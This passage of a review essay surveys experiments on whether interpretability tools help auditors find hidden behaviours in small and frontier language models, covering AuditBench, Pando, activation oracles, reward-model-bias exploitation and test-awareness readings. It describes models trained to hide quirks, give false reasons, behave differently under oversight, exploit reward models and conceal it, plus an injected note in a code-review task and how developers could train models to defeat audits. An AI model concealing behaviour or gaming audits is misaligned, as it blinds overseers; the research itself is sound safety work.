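Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, showed that this can happen even when the models behave alike. They used seven methods to train small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. Then they gave an activation oracle's answers to an investigator model and measured how often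 the investigator identified the quirk.

The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on the models that had learned the quirk directly. Szablewski and colleagues also trained "student" models on the outputs of models with a quirk, again matching how often the quirk appeared. The investigator succeeded only 16.3% of the time on the students of trained models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family of models they tested, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the gap. They suggest that directly trained models may be easier to interpret partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style, which students do not inherit. The models had about a billion parameters, and larger models with dangerous behaviours might differ. But the result shows that a tool's success on one set of models may not carry over to others with the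 same visible behaviour.

A tool can help with some models and hurt with others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours. They taught the behaviours through either documents describing them or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent could chat with each model, with or without one extra tool. With the weaker training against confessing, adding a white-box tool raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but left it at about 34% for models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the average by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for models trained on conversations.

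Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one way of training models can create false confidence. Their success rates also don't measure audit power in the sense used here, because there was no false-alarm rate. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, so a tool that encouraged an auditor to see hidden behaviours everywhere would not be penalised.

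*MechAudit-40* (2026) uses a design closer to what an auditor needs. It tests a white-box detector against 40 ways of attacking a language model, on five target models. For each attack, it fits the detector without examples of that attack, then measures the detection rate under a fixed limit on false alarms. It reports the worst result for each attack as well as the mean, because a detector can separate attacked models from clean ones well on average and still miss some attacks entirely.

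Leaving out one attack at a time tests for unfamiliar problems, but the researchers still chose all the attacks. A developer who wants a model to pass an audit can look for a training method that defeats the auditor's tool, and training that rewards a model for passing could defeat it unintentionally. The auditor then needs to know the tool's lowest power against any training method that could be used, which an average over past models can't establish. Cryptographic hardness results imply that for some properties this minimum is barely above the false-alarm rate for every efficient auditor, because models with and without the property can be computationally indistinguishable.

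## Definitions based on decisions and on hypotheses ruled out

A gain in bits doesn't reflect how harmful a mistake would be, and because it is an average, it guarantees nothing about any particular model. Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models have proposed other definitions, based on the decisions an explanation improves or on the possible models it rules out. Most of this work concerns models that classify rows of data, such as loan applications, so its results don't automatically apply to language models.

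### The value of a better decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by the improvement it allows in a specific decision. An auditor might have to approve a model or hold it back, with a payoff u that depends on the action a and on the true answer to the question Y. With evidence X, an ideal decision maker works out the probabilities of Y and picks the best action, which gives an average payoff of

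R(X) = E[max_a E[u(a,Y) | X]].

R(∅) is the best average payoff with no evidence. If the action is to state probabilities for Y and the payoff is the log of the probability given to the true answer, then R(X) − R(∅) is the mutual information between X and Y. Other payoffs give other values. Guo and colleagues define three quantities, written here with B for the evidence people already have and D for the decisions they make without the tool:

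- The theoretical value, R(B) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain by using B perfectly. It depends on the decision and not on the tool.
- The complementary value, R(B) − R(D), is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't yet capture. The tool output W could supply R(D,W) − R(D) of it directly.
- The behavioural value is the change in people's average payoff when they receive the tool's output, ideally measured in a randomized experiment.

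If a tool computes W from B alone, then R(B,W) = R(B), so W does not help an ideal decision maker who already has B. They could compute W themselves, so any strategy that uses both is also available with B alone. Guo and colleagues derive this result, the decision-making counterpart of the data processing inequality, from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell.

Real decision makers can still benefit. Some take in only a noisy version of the evidence, and an explanation may help them reach the same conclusion more easily. Others know the right probabilities but choose actions unreliably, and an explanation may help them judge when to trust the model's prediction. But people who don't know how the predictions or explanations relate to the truth can't benefit unless the explanation states this relationship directly, for example as the probability that the prediction is right.

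The benefit is often small. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a classifier raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that the content of an explanation was useful, unless the experiment includes a control such as random highlighting.

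Their interpretability example is a small audit. They trained one transformer on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The language model Qwen3-14B stood in for a human investigator. It was given an input and text generated by one of the transformers, and had to judge whether that transformer had been trained on the toxic comments. In some conditions, it was also given descriptions of up to five sparse autoencoder features, which Qwen3-14B had also written.

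Three features were enough for an ideal decision maker to get nearly all the available value. Qwen's accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, and it rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the investigator failed to extract much of the available information, and that training might help.

The ideal benchmark has two weaknesses. With only two networks, an ideal decision maker could succeed by recognizing any difference between them, even one unrelated to toxicity. The features also describe the activations of whichever network ran, so they may carry information that the text lacks, in which case R(B,W) can exceed R(B). The estimation method can't detect this because it groups the texts so that they are always at least as informative as the features.

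Auditors may also disagree about payoffs. Someone who considers a missed problem nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag a model whenever the chance of a problem exceeds 10%, while someone who considers them equally bad should wait until it exceeds 50%. Guo and colleagues use the fact that any decision problem about a yes-or-no question breaks down into threshold decisions like these. If one tool is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for every decision. A tool that only has a higher score in bits may still be less valuable for some decisions.

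### Shrinking the set of possible functions

An auditor may be unable to assign probabilities or payoffs. The approach in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) requires neither. It starts from a class F of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees. After seeing the model's prediction for one input x₀, the auditor can discard every function that gives a different prediction for x₀, which leaves the set F_predict. After seeing the explanation as well, the auditor can also discard every function that would have received a different explanation. This leaves F_explain, which is smaller than F_predict or equal to it.

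An explanation is *non-trivial* if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, but this is a very low bar. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient at x₀ is almost always zero. Learning this rules out only the trees that jump exactly at x₀, which hardly helps. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation *informative* only if it restricts predictions on other inputs. For a random sample S of n inputs, the condition is

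Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0,

where F|S is the set of all combinations of predictions that functions in F can give on S. In other words, the explanation must have some chance of excluding a pattern of predictions that was possible before.

They apply the definition to four popular methods, including SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output and its average output and divides it among the input's features. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 50,000 and age below 40", where most inputs that satisfy it get the same answer as x₀. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different answer from x₀.

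| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees up to a fixed depth, or of any depth if the rule has no exceptions |
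| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and continuous functions, if it is just some input with a different answer | The same classes, if it is the closest such input |

The negative results have similar proofs. The proof that gradients are uninformative starts with any function that fits the prediction at x₀ and changes it inside a ball around x₀ that is too small to contain any sampled input. The new function can have any gradient at x₀ and still give the same predictions on the whole sample. This works even for linear functions with tiny wiggles added, although the gradient of an exactly linear function reveals everything about it. Explanations at more inputs don't help, because the same change can be made around any finite number of them.

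An explanation can also be uninformative because the auditor already knows too much about the model. If the auditor already knows that the model is linear with a gradient of 1 for every feature, the gradient adds no information.

These results cover only what an auditor can conclude with certainty. An auditor who thinks sharp fluctuations in the model's output are unlikely could still learn a lot from a gradient, and mutual information would reflect that. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability arguments to future work, along with text and language models. They also stress that being informative is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful. Their results mean that a developer who supplies explanations should also supply evidence that the model is simple or stable enough for the explanations to limit how it could behave on other inputs.

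Their only point about auditing is that local explanations are hard to audit, for which they cite *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), by Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg. That paper concerns an auditor who checks whether a developer's explanations match the model. The auditor needs several data points inside the region that each explanation describes, so smaller regions require more data. Passing the check wouldn't be enough to make the explanations trustworthy, since matching the model is only one property of a good explanation.

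### Reading an attribution as a hypothesis test

People often use feature attributions to answer yes-or-no questions. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the model's results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) treats this kind of inference as a hypothesis test. The user uses the attribution at one input to decide which of two behaviours the model has near that input, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output.

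The test's *sensitivity* is its lowest detection rate over all models with the behaviour in question. Its *specificity* is its lowest rate of correct negatives over all models with the other behaviour. Sensitivity is therefore worst-case audit power, and 1 minus specificity is the worst-case false-alarm rate.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on some reference inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input. For any such method and any test based on it,

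sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity.

Random guessing already achieves equality, so in the worst case the attribution doesn't help. The theorem assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models can combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. The second assumption holds for neural networks of reasonable size.

For example, if a model has one feature and the reference input is 0, completeness forces the score at x = 1 to be f(1) − f(0). The models f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² both get a score of 1, but at x = 1 the first has slope 1 and the second has slope −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every combination of score and local behaviour occurs in some model.

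They also state that plain gradients are enough to answer one such question perfectly, whether a small change in a feature noticeably changes the output, if the neighbourhood is small enough. For a single model, this follows from the definition of a gradient. But their proposition uses one neighbourhood for a whole class of models, which requires a limit on how fast gradients can change. For example, all the functions Kx² have a gradient of zero at x = 0, yet in any fixed neighbourhood some hardly change and others change a lot. The same limit makes gradients informative for Günther and colleagues.

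Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

They suggest querying the model directly. About 20,000 queries can show whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out a brute-force search of a language model's inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders or verbalizers, because their outputs aren't complete and linear attributions. It is still a reason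 for auditors to test a tool on pairs of models that differ in exactly the behaviour they care about.

### Counting the queries saved

If queries can answer the question anyway, an explanation is useful when it reduces how many the auditor needs. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, calculate this for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as an applicant's sex. The auditor sends inputs to the model's owner, who returns a label and an explanation for each. Let s be the share of input pairs, differing only in that feature, that get different labels. An (ε, δ)-auditor must

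- answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if s is above ε, and
- always answer "no" if s is zero.

This amounts to an audit power of at least 1 − δ at a false-alarm rate of zero, for effects larger than ε.

Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs until the model gives the two inputs in a pair different labels. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes about 300 pairs. For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the explanation is the closest counterfactual. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the classifier's weight vector, so the counterfactual changes a feature only if that feature has a nonzero weight.

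In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, because an anchor may cover only points whose labels the auditor could already infer. But with typical anchors, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to learn a linear classifier on income data. Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, where the explanation is the path of yes-or-no splits that led to the label. For a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries on average with these explanations and 905 with random testing.

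These savings depend on the owner's honesty. If the owner answers every query with a different model, the auditor can't tell. If only the explanations might be false, the auditor can check them, but checking an anchor's accuracy to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Random testing needs only about 1/ε samples, so an auditor who expects lies should ignore the anchors.

The framework also covers only *testable* properties, meaning those that are the same for any two models that give the same output on every input. This excludes some facts about how a model processes its inputs, since two models can behave identically for different reasons. No number of ordinary queries could tell such models apart, so "queries saved" can't measure how much a tool reveals by distinguishing them.

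### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a more mechanical test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's output from the explanation. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, cⱼ, which gives that feature's effect at each value, and add up the curves:

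g(x) = α₀ + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ).

The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that g reproduces on new data. Only the constant α₀ is fitted. If a flexible learner replaced the sum, it might find patterns that the explanation doesn't contain, and the score would then partly measure the learner.

On 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.80 on average. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies, scored 0.70, and LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, scored 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, all the scores fell below zero, so the metric responds to the explanation's content. In a similar test, some established quality metrics scored damaged explanations higher than intact ones.

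The ranking depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of the model. In simulations with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse. Real features are usually related, and SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets.

In a further control, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's predictions at each feature value, without using any explanation, and built curves from those averages. With one fitted coefficient per feature, these curves scored 0.78, compared with 0.82 for SHAP, so most of SHAP's score could be obtained from the predictions alone.

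They also warn against an alternative that predicts the output for a new input by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby inputs. Each total equals the model's output minus a constant, regardless of how it is divided among the features, so invented attributions with the same totals would get the same score.

The main weakness for audits is that R² averages over all inputs. Suppose a model answers 0 or 1 equally often and a hidden trigger flips its answer on 1 input in 1,000. An explanation that describes everything except the trigger would have an R² of 0.996. The construction also only adds up the separate effects of features, so it misses interactions between them.

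### One example under each definition

The toy model allows a direct comparison with V-information. Suppose the auditor knows that the model computes either a (if s = 0) or a XOR b (if s = 1), with equal probability, and wants to know whether b ever affects the output. The auditor has seen the model answer 0 when both inputs are 0. Both functions give this answer, so the observation doesn't help distinguish them.

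A tool reports the SHAP values at that input, using all four possible inputs as the reference. If s = 0, a gets −½ and b gets 0. If s = 1, each gets −¼. Suppose the loss is 10 for approving a model that uses b and 4 for holding back one that doesn't.

| Measure | Result | What it needs that the others don't |
|---|---|---|
| V-information | 1 bit, for a logistic regression | A set V of predictors, scored by log loss |
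| Decision value | Expected cost falls from 2 to 0 | Possible actions and their payoffs |
| Functions ruled out | One of the two functions remains | A class of possible functions, but no probabilities |
| Hypothesis test | 100% sensitivity and specificity | Two rival behaviours, and a guarantee for every model with either one |
| Queries saved | 1 | Truthful answers, and a property that behaviour settles |
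| Induced predictor | R² = 1 if s = 0, and R² = 0 if s = 1 | A fixed rule that turns explanations into predictions |

The induced predictor fails when s = 1, even though the SHAP values show that b matters. In this case, each input's SHAP value is −¼ when the model answers 0 and +¼ when it answers 1. For any fixed value of a, these values average to zero over b, and the same holds with a and b swapped. Both curves are therefore flat, so the predictor always outputs one half.

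The decision value depends on the losses. If holding back a model caused no loss, the auditor would always do so and the tool's decision value would be zero, but the other rows of the table would not change.

The perfect test result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the class contains only two functions. Even if the auditor knew only that the model was some function of two bits, the answer would leave eight possibilities, and the SHAP values would identify the right one. But a single query with b = 1 would also settle the original question, so the tool is worth using only if it takes less work than that query.

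## What experiments have measured

Few studies give an observer the same questions with and without an interpretability tool. Those that do mostly report accuracy or AUROC instead of bits. AUROC, called AUC earlier, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Some tools don't improve these scores, and the clearest gains come from models that researchers fine-tuned to hide something.

### Planted rules with true, false or missing reasons

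When an auditing agent does better with a tool, the tool may have exposed something inside the target model, but the agent might have done just as well by asking the model to explain itself. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder*. Their benchmark, Pando, addresses it by controlling how honestly each target model explains its decisions.

Zhong and colleagues made the 720 target models by fine-tuning copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They trained each one to follow a random decision tree that uses one to four of the ten input fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its answer might depend on the level of oversight, the estimated risk and whether logging is on. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on a second rule that shares no fields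 with the real one. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

The question Y is what the model will answer on a new input. The baseline is a list of ten random inputs with the model's answers, and the tool output W covers the same ten inputs. The observer is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 reads the evidence and writes a rule, then GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The researchers obtained a model's stated reasons by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

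The table shows the observer's average accuracy. Relevance patching is a variant of gradient attribution, and circuit tracing estimates how a model's features affect one another and the model's answer.

| Evidence added to the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
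| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models gave no reasons or false ones, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, but the other tools didn't reliably help. When the reasons were true, reading them worked better than any tool. The advantage of relevance patching was largest when evidence was scarce. With three answers instead of ten, its advantage was about 10 points for models that gave no reasons or false ones.

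Relevance patching helped much more with the simpler question of which fields the rule uses. For models that gave no reasons, it raised the observer's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong fields, from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. With four-field rules, F1 rose by 22.7 points but accuracy rose by only 3.6, because the observer still had trouble working out the exact thresholds. The tool could therefore be more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether oversight affects a model's decisions than to one who wants to predict every decision.

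The table doesn't show what a tool adds to a model's stated reasons, because the observers with tools did not see the reasons. Relevance patching scored 2.4 points below true reasons, but the two together might have done better than either alone.

The gains also look smaller when compared with a program that assumes the rule is a decision tree. Zhong and colleagues tested such a program, which takes a majority vote among sampled trees that fit the ten answers. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings, which is about as good as GPT-5.1 with gradient attribution and, for models with false reasons, nearly as good as relevance patching. A real auditor would rarely know what form a hidden rule takes, and the program might also have improved with relevance scores. But an observer who knew what kind of rule to look for could have learned some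 of what the gradient methods seemed to add from the ten answers alone.

An auditor with black-box access could also do better than the baseline, which used ten random inputs. The auditor might instead choose inputs that differ in one field at a time and see when the answer flips.

### What the tools were reading

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues studied 80 models that decide whether to buy a car, using five fields with two possible values each. They turned each tool's output into a score for each field, then measured how much of the variation in scores the field alone explained, and how much more was explained by whether the model's rule used that field.

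| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient attribution | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, raw activations | 10% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features selected by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives colour a high or low score largely because it is colour, whether or not the model's decision depends on it. Its output carries information about the input, not the rule. The gradient methods measure how the answer responds to each field, which comes much closer to showing whether the decision depends on that field.

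This analysis bypasses GPT-5.1, so the observer's inability to interpret good evidence was probably not the only cause of the failures. Better use of the tools didn't help much either. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the observer. The best version beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, mostly within the margin of error. The search found no new source of information.

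Pando's models are small, and their inputs are labelled fields. Zhong and colleagues argue that this should make the task easier than a real audit, so the failures are worrying. But a tool might do better on a larger model with richer features, and Pando cannot test that.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A planted decision tree may be a poor guide to behaviour that arises in ordinary training, so *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied the latter. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out surprising behaviour and edits the prompts to look for its cause. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus 4.6 renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in 1 of 30.

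Y is whether a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15, to keep sampling noise from determining the answer. The baseline consists of the transcript, a description of the behaviour, its usual rate and the edit. The observer is a frontier model that gives a probability and can call one tool up to five times. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

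| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the observers. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. With Opus 4.8 as the observer, allowing more or fewer tool calls or token positions changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success.

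Gemini did much worse with the two autoencoders, losing up to 0.139, so optional ignorance failed in practice.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Opus 4.8 checked the descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behaviour and found an explicit statement of the cause in only 3. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. The clues alone predicted which edits would change the behaviour with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001, because the observer could already get nearly all of the relevant information from the transcript.

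The descriptions also made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that did not. In one case from an earlier run, a user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

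In another case, the descriptions helped the observer. Gemma had misread code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The descriptions repeated this misreading and never mentioned decompilers. The observer correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake if the code appeared by itself.

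Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model could try the edit themselves, so doing well on this test would not by itself make a tool useful. The test is a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a behaviour. Failing the test is evidence, though only indirect, that a tool would also do badly on those questions.

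The study has other limits. All three tools read activations, and a method that reads weights or circuits might show causes more clearly. The researchers also barred the observer from changing the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the best possible score without such changes, since some effects may be unpredictable. The main results cover only behaviours with a fairly concrete cause, although the tools didn't help on the unfiltered set either.

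### Whether the original run matters

A model might predict its own behaviour better than another model could. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect each of the two models. Each model predicted the effects on the other just as well as the other did. Li, Guo and colleagues had found that each of these models predicted its own behaviour better than the other could, but on the narrower question of whether a hint changed an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or may appear on a broader task only with more training.

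Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much it helps to have the activations from the run that produced the behaviour, instead of activations from a similar run of the same model. In their main task, a model reads a forum post and judges whether its author was in the wrong, after the user has hinted at an answer. The model answers with one letter and no written reasoning. It agrees with the hint in every case, and Y is whether it would have answered differently without the hint.

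The observer is a monitor, a small trained add-on to the target model. It switches on only after the conversation has ended, and can then use everything the model computed during it. Oldfield and colleagues trained separate monitors on the original run and on three altered runs:

- one with a paraphrased post
- one that packs the whole conversation into a single message
- one that repeats the conversation exactly, after a system prompt saying that it is a replay.

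Each monitor had to predict the behaviour from the original run. The next table compares the original-run monitor with the best of the other three and with a much simpler predictor, the answer margin. This margin is the gap between the log probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers.

| Target model | AUROC, answer margin | AUROC, original run | Lead over the best altered run (95% interval) |
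|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.010 (0.003 to 0.018) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.019) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.009 (0.005 to 0.014) |

Most of the monitor's success therefore does not require the original activations. The lead looks small partly because there was little room for improvement. For Qwen3-32B, the best altered run already ranked about 96% of pairs correctly, so a lead of 0.014 removes about a third of the remaining errors.

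In a second task, the model reviews a proposed code change, and an injected note tells it to accept the change. On the two models tested, the original run scored about 0.01 higher than the best altered run. For Gemma-4-12B, the answer margin did slightly better than the monitor, though the difference could be due to chance.

The original run was often more useful in cases where paraphrasing the post changed what the model would have answered without the hint. All the predictors did worse on these cases. The AUROC of the answer margin was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases, but the original-run monitor still had the highest average for every model. The model's answer presumably depends on small details in these cases, so a similar run is a poorer substitute for the original.

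The original run also helped the monitor when it saw Qwen3-14B answer without a hint and had to predict whether a hint would change that answer. So the advantage doesn't depend on seeing the model follow a hint.

Every monitor in this experiment runs on the target model's own weights, and two of the three altered runs contain the exact text. For those two, as in the known-weights case, the original activations add no mutual information. The lead of up to 0.014 measures how much easier the original activations are for this kind of monitor to use. This is narrower than the value of white-box access, because the experiment didn't compare the monitor with a separate model that only reads the transcript. Oldfield and colleagues also leave open why the original run helps.

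### Secrets trained into a model

Tools have done better when researchers fine-tuned a model to hide something. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on such models. Twenty of them play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word but never stating it. Others receive encoded instructions that they follow but do not reveal. The researchers asked each model for its secret, collected the activations while it gave an evasive answer, and then asked the oracle a direct question.

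The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For the encoded instructions, the rates were 59% and 52%. These comparisons are with white-box methods, so they don't show the oracle's gain over a black-box auditor. The strongest black-box method had the model complete a user message that began with words like "The secret is...". The oracle matched or beat it on two of the three kinds of secret.

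The source of the oracles' answers is unusually clear in this experiment because the researchers trained each oracle on activations from the original model, before the secret was fine-tuned into it. The oracle therefore couldn't have known the secret from its own weights, although it could still guess.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on their own version of the invented-biography test from Li and colleagues. Its accuracy was about 14% for open models, compared with 5% for an untrained verbalizer, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They warn that the oracle often guesses and doesn't indicate when its answers are uncertain.

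Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders in a full audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fake Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the audited model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

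Anthropic reports that when the auditor could not search the training data, it found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and under 3% without it. A different autoencoder, a sparse one, didn't help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

How much the autoencoder helped depended heavily on which training data the auditor could search. When the auditor could search only the part containing the fake study, it often found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder did help when the auditor could search all the training data. Without it, the auditor did worse than when it searched the one part alone, because it expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

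Several details limit what the result shows. Some of the content may have come from the autoencoder's copy of the target's weights. The autoencoder revealed the motive when it read a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when it read a later one. It also did not significantly increase the number of biases the auditor found.

The grading may also have favoured the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which an auditor without such a tool has less chance to provide. They checked the rubric against their own judgement of 22 reports. Since they used only one target model and no clean model for comparison, the win rate doesn't measure audit power.

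AuditBench covers far more models, and its results are less favourable to interpretability. Its models have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the target, which requires only black-box access. The success rates given earlier suggest that white-box tools helped mainly on the easier models.

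Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but did not improve the agent's performance. The agent might rarely use the tool, fail to separate the useful output from the noise, or draw the wrong conclusion. Such mistakes raise the excess loss δ_BW in the earlier formula for the measured gain.

### Readings of test awareness

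The autoencoder paper's tests of whether Opus 4.6 recognizes evaluations are harder to score, because nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and generated a description at each one. They counted the model as aware of being evaluated if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

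By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote about being tested. Anthropic reported a rate of 16% on one of the evaluations, which gives the model a chance to take destructive actions while coding.

The researchers chose 5% because 2 of 50 transcripts from everyday coding work were flagged, which they treated as a rough noise level. But with so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Each transcript also had 50 chances to be flagged, so if the grader wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

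The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, references to being tested appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

In the experiment described earlier, the researchers pushed the activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure moved as expected on all six evaluations in the main run. But they compared the descriptions only with what the model wrote about being tested, which is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would be a reader's judgment of how much each transcript looks like a test. Without that comparison, the percentages do not show that the descriptions reveal more than a reader could learn from the transcript.

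### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning a quirk into a model stores information in its weights that a tool could reveal but ordinary transcripts do not show. The causes of an ordinary model's behaviour are often visible in the prompt, so a strong reader can guess many of them without a tool. This explanation is an inference from the results as a whole. Karvonen and colleagues offer a similar one for why tools failed in the CHIVE experiment. They note that a fine-tuned secret often shows up as a concept absent from the conversation, which makes it easy to spot.

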